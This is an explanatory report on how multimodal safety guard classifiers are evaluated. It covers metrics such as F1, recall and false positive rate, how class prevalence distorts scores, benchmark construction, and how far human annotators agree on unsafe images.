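# Measuring the Accuracy and Generalization of Multimodal Guard Classifiers

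## What does a multimodal guard decide, and how is a decision marked right or wrong?

A multimodal guard classifier, or guard, is a model that takes an image, a sound clip, a video or a mix of these with text, and labels the content safe or unsafe under a written policy. It is separate from the assistant, the model that answers the user. Meta, Google, NVIDIA and several university groups have released guards since 2024, usually with test scores. These scores are hard to compare, and the same guard can look strong in one paper and weak in another. This is partly because test sets differ in what a guard has to judge and in who supplied the right answers.

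A verdict is also right or wrong only relative to a policy. *LLAVAGUARD* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of cannabis, which some countries ban and others allow, so the correct label for the same photograph can differ between policies. Its policy divides unsafe content into a taxonomy, or list, of nine categories, and for each one lists what an image should not contain and what it may. Nudity, for instance, can be acceptable in medical or educational material. If an operator moves an item from one list to the other, the correct label changes too.

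### Where a guard sits

A guard in a chat product can check the user's message before it reaches the assistant (input filtering), the assistant's response before it reaches the user (output filtering), or both. According to *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta's model card (a developer's public description) for one such guard, input filtering catches unsafe content early, while output filtering gives the assistant a chance to answer a bad request safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also led to more refusals.

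An image generator's output is a picture, so the guard has to check the picture. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* recommends using ShieldGemma 2, which classifies only images, either as an input filter for models that read images or as an output filter for models that generate them.

A guard can also check a collection of images outside any conversation. Developers train image models on more web pictures than anyone could check by hand, and Helff and colleagues built LlavaGuard partly to label such collections. Their smaller model takes 0.075 seconds per image on one A100 graphics processor, or about 21 hours for a million images.

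### What the guard has to judge

Suppose a user uploads an ordinary photograph of a bank and asks, "How can I steal money from here?", and the assistant refuses. The photograph and the response are safe, but the request is unsafe. The demonstration in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) pairs the same question with a photograph and a refusal, and the expected output is unsafe for the user and safe for the response. In a second version, the response describes a way into the vault, and both labels are unsafe.

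*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three judgment targets by what the guard reads: the image alone (*I*), the image and request (*I*, *q*), or the image, request and response (*I*, *q*, *a*). A guard that judges the response uses the request only as context, so it is wrong to flag a refusal because the request was harmful.

A guard also cannot judge the request without its image, since the harm may lie in the combination. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, pair the words "I want to fly" with a picture of a person standing on a rooftop. Each is harmless alone, but together they suggest suicide. Other requests are ambiguous even with the image. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, describe a user who sends a picture of several objects and asks "how do I buy this". Whether that is safe depends on which object the user means. For such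 cases they recommend judging the response instead.

### From the guard's output to a verdict

Most of these guards are language models that can also take in images, so they answer in words. When a user asks Llama Guard 4 how to make a bomb, it writes "unsafe" and, on the next line, "S9", its code for indiscriminate weapons. Some guards write much more. In *GuardReasoner-VL*, Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a guard to write out its reasoning before the verdict, and the larger version produces about 208 tokens (words or pieces of words) per item.

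A program then has to find the verdict in the text, and it needs a rule for unusual outputs such as refusals. Chi and colleagues compared their guard with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, which sometimes refused to classify the content. They counted each refusal as a verdict of "unsafe".

The other type of output is a number. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and an evaluator can read those probabilities directly. Google's instruction to ShieldGemma 2 contains the policy, asks whether the image violates it, and requires an answer that starts with "Yes" or "No". The evaluator takes the probabilities of those two tokens. A common way to merge them into one score is

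score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

so that 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give 0.75. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, the score above which content counts as unsafe. A guard that simply writes the likelier of the two words has a threshold too, in effect 0.5, although its user never sees it.

### Counting right and wrong

An evaluator marks a verdict by comparing it with the reference label, the safe or unsafe label the test set gives each item. For example, a test set might contain 100 images, 40 of them unsafe, and a guard might flag 36 of the 100.

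| | Guard flags the image | Guard lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: unsafe | 30 true positives | 10 false negatives | 40 |
| Reference label: safe | 6 false positives | 54 true negatives | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference labels, here (30 + 54) / 100, or 84%. Recall is the share of unsafe images that the guard flags, 30 / 40 or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unsafe, 30 / 36 or 83%. The false positive rate is the share of safe images that the guard wrongly flags, 6 / 60 or 10%. The six wrongly flagged images affect both precision and the false positive rate, but they make up 17% of the flagged images and 10% of the safe images.

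F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 79%. Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it stays close to the lower of precision and recall, which matters when a model rarely flags anything. In *LLaVAShield*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models on long dialogues with images. Ovis2-34B flagged only 10% of the dialogues whose user side was unsafe, with a precision of 94%. Its F1 was 18%, whereas an ordinary average of precision and recall would be 52%.

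F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. Huang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both use the unsafe class, as is usual for guards. For the 100 images, using the safe class instead would give a precision of 54 / 64 and a recall of 54 / 60, raising F1 from 79% to 87% without changing any verdict.

Results from Meta's internal test set show why one measure is seldom enough. Chi and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose model, flagged 94% of the unsafe requests (its recall), while Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 62%. But GPT-4o mini also flagged 68% of the safe requests, against 5% for the guard. When Llama Guard 3 Vision judged responses instead of requests, its recall rose to 92% and its false positive rate fell to 1.6%, which fits Chi and colleagues' view that requests are harder to classify. The comparison with GPT-4o mini favours the guard because the test set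 follows the taxonomy Meta used to train it.

Some evaluators measure false positives separately, on material they assume is harmless. NVIDIA ran Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety on three general question-answering sets, assuming every item was safe. The guard flagged 3% of the 10,500 items in MMMU, 6% of the 5,188 in DocVQA and 0.1% of the 3,088 in AI2D.

### The guards

Eight guards appear repeatedly in published comparisons, and Wang and colleagues gave six of them the same set of tests. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

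| Guard | Developer and year | Size | What it judges | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Meta, 2024 | 11 | Request or response, with one image | "Safe" or "unsafe", with codes for 13 categories |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta, 2025 | 12 | Request or response, with several images | The same, with a fourteenth category for text only |
| LlavaGuard | Technical University of Darmstadt and partners, 2024 | 0.5 and 7 | Image alone | Rating, category and rationale |
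| ShieldGemma 2 | Google, 2025 | 4 | Image alone | "Yes" and "No" probabilities for sexual, dangerous or violent content |
| GuardReasoner-VL | National University of Singapore and Nanyang Technological University, 2025 | 3 and 7 | Image, request or response | Reasoning, then "harmful" or "unharmful" |
| LLaVAShield | RealAI and partner universities, 2025 | 7 | Both sides of a dialogue with several turns | Rating, violated categories and rationale for each side |
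| OmniGuard | Fudan University, University of California, Davis, and Uniphore, 2025 | 3 and 7 | Text, image, video, audio or a mix | Label, categories and a written critique |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA, 2026 | 4 | Request and response, with or without an image | A label for each, with categories on request |

A guard can fail a test because the test asks it to judge something it wasn't built to judge. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 of 0.5% on 3,295 images with no user request and 54.9% on images that came with requests. Meta built the guard for conversations, so the first figure is weak evidence of how well it does its intended job.

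### The test sets

People labelled two of the recurring test sets. For *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) gathered 12,932 images from LAION-5B, a huge public collection of web images, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated ones. Two of the researchers labelled each image independently. When they disagreed, a third labelled it too, and the majority decided. The team set aside 2,786 images, such as blurred ones, that they could not label safe or unsafe.

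Helff and colleagues built LlavaGuard's test set from the Socio-Moral Image Database, a research collection with plenty of violence but almost no sexual content, and added images from Google and Bing to cover underrepresented categories. Annotators gave each image a category and one of four severity ratings, which are grouped into safe and unsafe.

Other datasets were built mostly by models. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) built VLGuard by giving GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, images from existing datasets of memes, advertisements, private photographs and dangerous objects. GPT-4V wrote one instruction for each harmful image, and one safe and one unsafe instruction for each harmless image. The test set has 558 harmless and 442 harmful images, which gives 1,558 image-instruction pairs, 1,000 of them unsafe.

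In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) automated the whole process. Google's Gemini wrote questions about images from LAION-5B, and GPT-4V picked the better of two responses to each. This choice is only relative, so both responses may be safe or both unsafe. Wang and colleagues therefore list SPA-VL as having no absolute safety labels for requests or responses, and they describe its requests as harmful by construction. But when Zhang and colleagues ran MD-Judge, a text-only guard, on the training questions, it rated only 49% of them unsafe. Scoring guards on SPA-VL with safe and unsafe labels requires getting those labels from another source.

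BeaverTails-V comes from *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), in which GPT-4o graded question-answer pairs as safe, minor, moderate or severe. *Safe RLHF-V* justifies using a model by citing earlier work in which GPT-4o matched human annotators. The test set is small, with about 590 items and generally 28 to 30 per category, according to *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026).

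All the queries in *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) are harmful, because it was built to test whether assistants would answer them. Some are text only, and others come with a generated picture, an image of the key phrase, or both. With no safe queries in the set, a guard cannot produce a false positive, so accuracy and recall are equal. Huang and colleagues report the result as recall, and Zhu and colleagues report it as accuracy.

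| Test set | Size | Content | What carries a label | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench | 10,146 images, 4,048 unsafe | Web and AI-generated images, 11 categories | Image | Three of the authors |
| VLGuard, test part | 1,558 pairs, 1,000 unsafe | Images with instructions, 4 categories and 9 subcategories | Image and request | GPT-4V |
| LlavaGuard's test set | 824 items | Photographs and web images, 9 categories | Image | Human annotators |
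| SPA-VL | 100,788 items; 3,282 in the version that Liu and colleagues use | Web images with questions and responses, 53 subcategories | Preference between two responses | GPT-4V |
| BeaverTails-V | About 30,000 training and 590 test items | Images with questions and answers, 20 categories | Image and response; requests all unsafe | GPT-4o for the question-answer pairs |
| MM-SafetyBench | 5,040 items | Harmful queries, most with matching images, 13 scenarios | Request, always unsafe | Unsafe by design |

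A reader who knows how many safe and unsafe examples a test set contains can calculate a guard's false positive rate from its precision and recall, even if the results table omits it. On VLGuard, Huang and colleagues report a recall of 98.7%, a precision of 83.6% and an F1 of 90.5% for LLaVAShield, the best F1 in their comparison. VLGuard has 1,000 unsafe pairs and 558 safe instructions, so LLaVAShield correctly flagged 987 of the unsafe pairs and wrongly flagged about 193 of the safe instructions, a false positive rate of 35%. The same calculation for GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model with an F1 of 86.4%, gives about 10 wrong flags, or 2%.

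## What does a high accuracy or F1 score tell us?

LLaVAShield wrongly flags about a third of the safe instructions in VLGuard, but its F1 there is still above 90% because almost two thirds of the test pairs are unsafe. A program that flagged every pair would have an F1 of 78% on that set. A reader can't interpret a score without knowing the prevalence, which is the share of unsafe items in the test set, and the score that a guard with no skill would get on it.

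### The score for flagging everything

Let *p* be the prevalence. A guard that flags everything catches every unsafe item, so its recall is 1. Its precision is *p*, because a share *p* of the items it flags is unsafe. The formula for F1 then gives

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

In UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues labelled 4,048 of 10,146 images unsafe. The unsafe share *p* is therefore 0.40, and a classifier that flags every image gets an F1 of 57%. The same classifier would get 67% on a set that is half unsafe and 18% on one that is a tenth unsafe.

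Random guessing gets a lower F1 than flagging everything. A guard that flags a random share *q* of the items has a recall of *q* and a precision that is still *p*, so its F1 is 2pq / (p + q), which rises with *q*. Tossing a coin for each image in UnsafeBench would give an F1 of 44%. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) show that, in general, if a classifier's output carries no information, labelling every item positive maximizes F1. Such a classifier would maximize accuracy by giving every item the more common label. On UnsafeBench, that means passing every image, which would give an accuracy of 60% and an F1 of zero.

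Many published scores on UnsafeBench are below 57%. Llama Guard 4 scored 33% in Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) and 49% in Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026). Each report introduces a new guard and compares it with existing ones. *SingGuard* has results for 12 other models, and seven of them score below 57%, including Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, at 50% and ShieldGemma 2 at 53%. LlavaGuard is barely above, at 58%. In *PGuard*, LlavaGuard is the only one of six entries above 57%, and the three versions of PGuard score between 38% and 52%. Comparing these scores with 57% assumes that the test images have about the same unsafe share as the full dataset. *SingGuard* reports that there are 2,040 test images but not how many are unsafe.

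A guard below the line may still be useful. For a given F1, recall is lowest if the guard's precision is perfect, and highest if the guard also flags every safe image. In *PGuard*'s run, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 33% on UnsafeBench, which puts its recall between 19% and 49%. It therefore missed more than half of the unsafe images, but the F1 score alone doesn't show how many safe images it wrongly flagged, which could be anywhere from none to all.

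A comparison of text guards shows how badly F1 can mislead. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 texts, 54.7% of them unsafe. Flagging every text would give an F1 of 71%, higher than eight of the guards scored. One of the eight, PoliteGuard, is a small Intel model built to detect impoliteness. It flagged 59% of the unsafe texts and, by calculation from its precision, 54% of the safe ones, which is close to guessing. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard flagged only 25% of the unsafe texts but just 7% of the safe ones, so its flags were better evidence that a text was unsafe. Yet its F1 was 38%, compared with 58% for PoliteGuard.

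### Test sets with only unsafe items

On a set with no safe items, such as MM-SafetyBench, precision is 1 for any guard that flags something. Writing *r* for recall,

F1 = 2r / (1 + r), and so r = F1 / (2 − F1)

F1 on such a set is just recall on a different scale. The F1 scores that *SingGuard* reports for MM-SafetyBench therefore convert directly:

| Guard | F1 on MM-SafetyBench | Recall |
|---|---|---|
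| LLaVAShield | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| SingGuard, 8 billion parameters | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.5% | 44.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 51.1% | 34.3% |
| LlavaGuard | 27.3% | 15.8% |

Converting F1 to recall makes most of the scores look worse. Llama Guard 4's F1 of 61.5% means that it missed more than half of the harmful queries. Differences near the top also grow. For example, ShieldGemma 2 leads SingGuard by 8.5 points in F1 and 14.5 points in recall.

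A program that flagged everything would score 100% and come first in this table, so ShieldGemma 2's 96.6% is not evidence that it can tell harmful queries from harmless ones. On UnsafeBench, where it can both miss harmful content and flag harmless content, its F1 in the same report is lower than the score that flagging everything would get.

Averaging F1 over several test sets adds to the problem, because flagging everything earns a different score on each set. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with NVIDIA, ranks text guards by their average F1 on three sets. In one of them, ToxicChat, about 7% of the prompts are toxic, so flagging everything would score 13%. In another, XSTest, 200 of 450 prompts are unsafe, so flagging everything would score 62%. An F1 of 60% would be far better than flagging everything on ToxicChat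 and slightly worse on XSTest, but it would add the same amount to the average in both cases.

### From the test set to real traffic

Recall and the false positive rate each describe how a guard treats one class of items, so adding more safe items of the same kind changes neither. Precision combines the two classes. For a guard with recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

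*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) uses this dependence to predict how a classifier's precision will change when the mix of positive and negative cases changes. Consider a guard with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, checking 100,000 images:

| Unsafe share | Unsafe images flagged | Safe images flagged | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
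| 40% | 36,000 of 40,000 | 3,000 of 60,000 | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| 10% | 9,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 90,000 | 67% | 77% | 94.5% |
| 1% | 900 of 1,000 | 4,950 of 99,000 | 15% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 90 of 100 | 4,995 of 99,900 | 2% | 3% | 95% |

The guard is the same in every row. When 40% of images are unsafe, roughly the share in UnsafeBench, more than nine in ten of its flags are correct, but when 0.1% are unsafe, only about one in 56 is. Accuracy rises slightly even though almost all the flags are now wrong. A guard that passed every image would be 99.9% accurate in the last row.

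This guard's false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09% for half its flags to be right at 0.1% prevalence. Some guards come fairly close on everyday material. *PGuard* tested guards on three sets of image-and-text inputs that it treats as benign traffic, and on average Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.47% of the inputs and LlavaGuard 0.99%. If a guard had Llama Guard 4's rate and a recall of 90%, which is generous, only 16% of its flags would be right at 0.1% prevalence.

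Harsh and colleagues' results show F1 changing in this way with real verdicts. Most of their texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset with a toxicity score for each text, and they labelled these texts unsafe if the score was above 0.5. They then tried other cutoffs, which changed the reference labels but not the guards' verdicts. Raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the unsafe share of the whole test set from 90.6% to 24.4%. The F1 of Alibaba's Qwen Guard fell from 82% to 49%, while Llama Guard 4's rose from 40% to 51%, slightly above Qwen Guard's.

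Harsh and colleagues describe the rankings as stable, which is true of the leading guards' recall but not of F1. A stricter cutoff lowers prevalence and also leaves only the more blatant texts in the unsafe class, which helps explain why Qwen Guard's recall rose from 71% to 92% as its F1 fell. Its F1 still improved relative to the F1 a guard would get by flagging everything, from 13 points below at the lower cutoff to 10 points above at the higher one.

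### Which measure answers which question

No single measure suits every purpose. Macro F1 is the plain average of two F1 scores, one with unsafe as the positive class and one with safe. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it summarizes the curve in one number. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is a guard's recall when an evaluator sets the threshold so that the guard wrongly flags a chosen share of safe items, such as 1%.

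| Measure | Question it answers | Result of flagging everything in UnsafeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What share of the verdicts on this particular mix is right? | 40% |
| Unsafe-class F1 | How well does the guard catch unsafe items without flagging much else, at this prevalence? | 57% |
| Macro F1 | How well does the guard recognize each of the two classes, if both count equally? | 29% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | How well do the guard's scores put unsafe items above safe ones, over all thresholds? | 40%, if every image gets the same score |
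| Recall at a fixed false positive rate | How much harm does the guard catch if the operator tolerates this many wrong flags? | Fails the limit, since it flags every safe image |

The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two models. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose models on about 200 texts from each of seven safety benchmarks, half harmful and half harmless. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while the open model OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless texts and missed 54% of the harmful ones. OLMo scored higher on accuracy (68% to 54%) and macro F1 (64% to 44%), but Llama scored higher on unsafe-class F1, at about 67% to 59% when calculated from the same error rates. A model that flagged every text in a balanced set would also have an unsafe-class F1 of about 67%.

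Macro F1 is better at exposing a guard that flags nearly everything, because such a guard scores very badly on the safe class. It still doesn't show whether a guard mostly flags safe content or misses harmful content. Hu therefore reports the false positive rate and the share of missed items separately. Artificial Analysis does the same with recall and the share of safe content a guard allows.

An evaluator can also remove the effect of prevalence from F1. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025), a critique of ranking classifiers by F1, includes a version that depends only on recall and the false positive rate:

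F1 at equal shares = 2r / (r + f + 1)

Recalculating a guard's F1 as if half the test set were unsafe makes it easier to compare scores from test sets with different proportions of unsafe examples. However, a guard that flags everything still scores 67% on this measure, and few operators have traffic that is half unsafe.

The area under the precision-recall curve requires a numerical score for each item, so an evaluator can't compute it from "safe" and "unsafe" answers alone. It also depends on prevalence. *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) defines the chance baseline as the share of positive cases. An area of 0.5 would therefore be a modest gain over chance on UnsafeBench but a very large one at 0.1% prevalence.

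*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) favours the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. Neither rate depends on prevalence, and the baseline area under the curve is always 0.5. But for guards, most of this area lies at false positive rates no operator would accept. Even 5% was far too high in the last row of the traffic example.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate avoids this by considering only a rate the operator could tolerate, and it is usually the most informative of these measures for choosing a guard. Setting the threshold that produces that rate is a separate problem. The measurement also requires many safe items, because at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the 6,098 safe images in UnsafeBench would produce only about six wrong flags.

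### Harmless but sensitive images

A guard's false positive rate depends on which safe items it is tested on, since some are much harder than others. A photograph of a mountain tests very little, but a surgical photograph or a nude painting tests whether the guard can tell harm from something that resembles it. *SingGuard* argues that many benchmarks have too few of these harder safe images, so a guard can appear strong by blocking anything that looks sensitive, including legitimate medical, artistic and educational material.

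Ant Group built SingGuard-Bench partly to correct this. It has 56,340 items, of which 54,340 are images or images with text. About 68% of these are harmless but sensitive:

| Part of SingGuard-Bench | Unsafe | Harmless but sensitive | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 10,697 | 29,966 | 42% |
| Images with text | 6,487 | 7,190 | 64% |
| Both | 17,184 | 37,156 | 48% |

The other 2,000 items test whether a guard follows rules that change from item to item. Half are unsafe under the rules supplied with them, so a guard that flagged everything would be 50% accurate.

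Suppose a guard has the 93% recall that ShieldGemma 2 had on MM-SafetyBench but wrongly flags half of all sensitive images. Its F1 would be 97% on a set of only unsafe items and 62% on the image and text parts of SingGuard-Bench.

UnsafeBench also contains difficult safe images. Qu and colleagues found their images by searching with 158 keywords for unsafe content, such as terms from the definitions of hate and self-harm, and the safe images are the results that annotators judged acceptable. The 40% prevalence of unsafe images also comes from this search, so it doesn't measure how common such images are on the web.

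Results on sensitive material exaggerate how often a guard will be wrong on everyday material. For text, *PGuard* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 12.9% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which people wrote to include words common in dangerous requests, but 0.43% of the prompts in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. An operator needs a rate like the one from Alpaca to estimate how many flags to expect per day, and a rate like the one from XSTest to judge whether doctors or art teachers will be able to use the product. A claim such as "90% recall at a 1% false positive rate" is incomplete unless it says which safe items were used to measure that rate.

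### Does recall matter most?

Some evaluators prioritize recall over a balance between precision and recall. Harsh and colleagues rank their guards by recall because, in their view, missing harmful content is a greater risk than flagging harmless content. They add that a recall of 25% is insufficient whatever the precision. Salinas-Medina and Liu (2026), in *RAG-Safe*, also put recall first in their moderation system. The argument is strong where one miss can do irreversible damage, and it is a fair criticism of guards that achieve high precision by flagging only the most obvious cases.

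But a ranking by recall alone favours whichever guard flags most, and a program that flagged every text would come first. Qwen Guard came first in Harsh and colleagues' ranking, with a recall of 84%. It has three labels, "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen Guard's recall would have been 47%, placing it tenth. They report that their choice lowered its precision from 89% to 69% and consider this worthwhile. Those figures imply that its false positive rate, the share of safe texts it wrongly flags, also rose from 7% to 46%.

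Hu offers a way to make the disagreement precise, by giving a miss a cost *c* relative to a wrong flag:

cost per item = (1 − p) × false positive rate + p × c × share of unsafe items missed

Putting recall first means choosing a large *c*, and how large it has to be depends on prevalence. When 0.1% of images are unsafe, the guard in the traffic example wrongly flags 4,995 images and catches 90, or about 55 wrong flags for each catch. Using it is better than passing everything only if a miss is more than about 55 times as bad as a wrong flag. Most people would put the ratio far higher for images of child abuse, but few would for mild profanity. Artificial Analysis similarly recommends favouring recall for child safety and clinical tools, and favouring fewer wrong flags for social platforms and creative tools.

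Hu used this formula to compare six general-purpose models at several prevalences and costs. When 1% of content was harmful, OLMo had the lowest cost even if a miss was weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, although it misses 54% of harmful texts. With that weighting, its cost was 0.15 per item, compared with 0.10 for passing everything, so an operator would do better using none of the six. OLMo would probably raise fewer false alarms in ordinary traffic, because the benchmarks include deliberately tricky harmless prompts. But at the same prevalence, weighting and recall, its false positive rate would have to drop from 10% to below 5% for it to do better than passing everything.

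## How far do people agree on which images are unsafe?

In all the scores so far, a guard's answer counts as correct if it matches the reference label. People or models write these labels, and two careful people can disagree about the same image. When they do, whether the guard's answer counts as correct depends on whose label is in the test set.

### How people make a reference label

UnsafeBench is a typical case. Qu and colleagues used written definitions of 11 harm categories from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E. Hate, for instance, includes hateful symbols, negative stereotypes and comparisons of certain groups to animals or objects. Two of the researchers labelled each of the 12,932 images safe, unsafe or not applicable, and a third settled disagreements. In a second round they assigned each unsafe image to a category, choosing the predominant one if several fitted.

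This procedure saves work, but if the first two labellers make the same mistake, nobody checks it. It also leaves out the 2,786 images whose final label was "not applicable", which were 13% of the web images and 29% of the AI-generated ones. A guard in a real product still has to classify images that are blurred or contain garbled text, and UnsafeBench can't measure how well it does this.

Other teams also discard disputed items. For their test set SafeAtlas-VL, Wang and colleagues had two models label each image and dropped any image the models labeled differently. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than the traffic a guard will face.

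### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two labellers give the same label. It can be misleading, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. Kappa subtracts that chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, two people might label 100 images like this:

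| | Second labeller: unsafe | Second labeller: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller: unsafe | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| First labeller: safe | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 80 of the 100 images. If each had called 40% of the images unsafe at random, they would have agreed on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58.

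Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two labellers. For UnsafeBench it was 0.47, which Qu and colleagues call moderate. It was similar for web images (0.49) and AI-generated ones (0.46). Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that can also handle missing labels and graded scales. When two people give many yes-or-no labels and say yes about equally often, alpha is almost the same as kappa.

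High raw agreement can go with a mediocre alpha if nearly all the items belong to one class. Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *AnimalFarm*, studied hateful images in which animals or toy characters stand in for groups of people. Two annotators independently labelled each of 13,124 generated images as hateful or not. They agreed on 96.0% of them, but alpha was only 0.562. The published counts show why:

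| First two labels | Images |
|---|---|
| Both hateful | 12,239 |
| Both not hateful | 364 |
| One of each | 521 |

About 95% of all the labels were "hateful". Two people assigning labels at random at that rate would agree on 90.9% of the images. The annotators agreed on 96.0%, which is 5.1 of the 9.1 points possible above chance, or 56%. They agreed far less on the rare "not hateful" label. When one annotator chose it, the other did so only 58% of the time.

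The effect is even stronger for the 7,956 images that the generators made directly from text prompts. Raw agreement was 98.2%, but alpha, calculated from the same counts, is about 0.06. Only 72 of these images were finally labeled not hateful, and the first two annotators had agreed on only five of those. The labels are good enough for measuring recall, since the first two annotators agreed on 99% of the images labeled hateful, but a false positive rate measured on the other 72 would mean very little.

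### Which harms do people agree on?

Agreement differs a lot between types of harm. Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, labelled about 1,300 AI-generated images as showing no or weak violation, a borderline case or an explicit violation. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, had eight people rate 1,500 images on a four-point scale for each of five harms. Their values of Fleiss' kappa are far apart:

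| Harm | *RISE*, minimal guidance | *Harmful Content Generation*, written guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity or sexual content | 0.46 to 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Graphic violence | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Self-injury or self-harm | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Suicide | 0.34 | Not rated separately |
| Stereotypes | Not rated | 0.62 |
| Hate | 0.24 | 0.61 |

Hate ranks lowest in both columns. Whether an image is hateful often depends on what a symbol means or what its maker intended, while nudity is usually visible. Chu and colleagues found the same pattern within hateful images, where explicit props such as a noose rarely caused disagreement but colours and clothing with unclear intent did.

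The gap between the columns probably has several causes. Kharlapenko and colleagues drew their labellers from the author team and gave them no detailed rubric and no examples. Labellers in the other study had guidelines that describe every point on the scale for every harm, with instructions to consider both how graphic an image is and what it seems intended to promote.

The studies also used different images. Kharlapenko and colleagues took theirs mostly from commercial generators with safeguards. For nudity, they deliberately oversampled images that an automated judge had scored highly, to resolve borderline cases. Giakoumoglou and colleagues used openly available generators with the external filters off, and prompts that asked for extreme content. They also had people rate every image for all five harms, so the right answer was often an obvious no. For example, 99.6% of the images made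 from hate prompts had no sexual content. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but doesn't adjust for how easy the images are to judge.

Agreement depends on the wording of the question as well as on who the labellers are. When the same eight people judged how realistic the same 1,500 images looked, kappa was only 0.46. All eight were of Greek cultural background, which may have raised agreement on hate and stereotypes in particular.

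*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) also reports high agreement. Its 17 trained annotators reached an alpha of about 0.80 using a defined five-point scale, but they judged assistants' responses rather than images.

A strict rule can still be a poor definition of harm, even when a high kappa shows that people apply it in the same way. In *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026), seven volunteers labeled about 6,000 memes under a guideline meant to reduce subjectivity, which counts a joke as safe only if it is free of sexual, violent, racial, religious and similar themes. This is easier to apply than a rule about whether the joke demeans anyone, because people mostly have to recognize a topic. But under this guideline, many of the harmless but sensitive images in SingGuard-Bench would count as unsafe.

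Precise rules can help people agree even on subtle harms. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) worked with disability experts to write guidelines on how generated images misrepresent people who are blind or have low vision, and people with dwarfism. Each guideline names six faults, such as mechanical-looking eyes or adults shown as fantasy characters. On a sample of 100 images, kappa between experts was 0.65 for blindness and low vision and 0.97 for dwarfism. The team then had a single expert label each of the 2,400 images, which is easier to justify for dwarfism because the experts agreed more.

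### Who disagrees, and why

The studies above mostly used small groups of similar people. The largest study of diverse raters on images is DIVE, which Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Whose View of Safety?*. They recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, and collected about 32 ratings for each of 1,000 AI-generated images. Reliability was only 0.24, on a scale like alpha's. That figure doesn't apply to ordinary images, because the team chose images on which earlier raters were most evenly split.

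The average differences between groups were small. When a woman and a man rated the same kind of image, the probability that the woman gave the higher harm score was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for Generation Z compared with Generation X. Combining traits revealed somewhat more. Black Generation Z raters agreed with each other about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else, a larger ratio than for all Black raters or all Generation Z raters.

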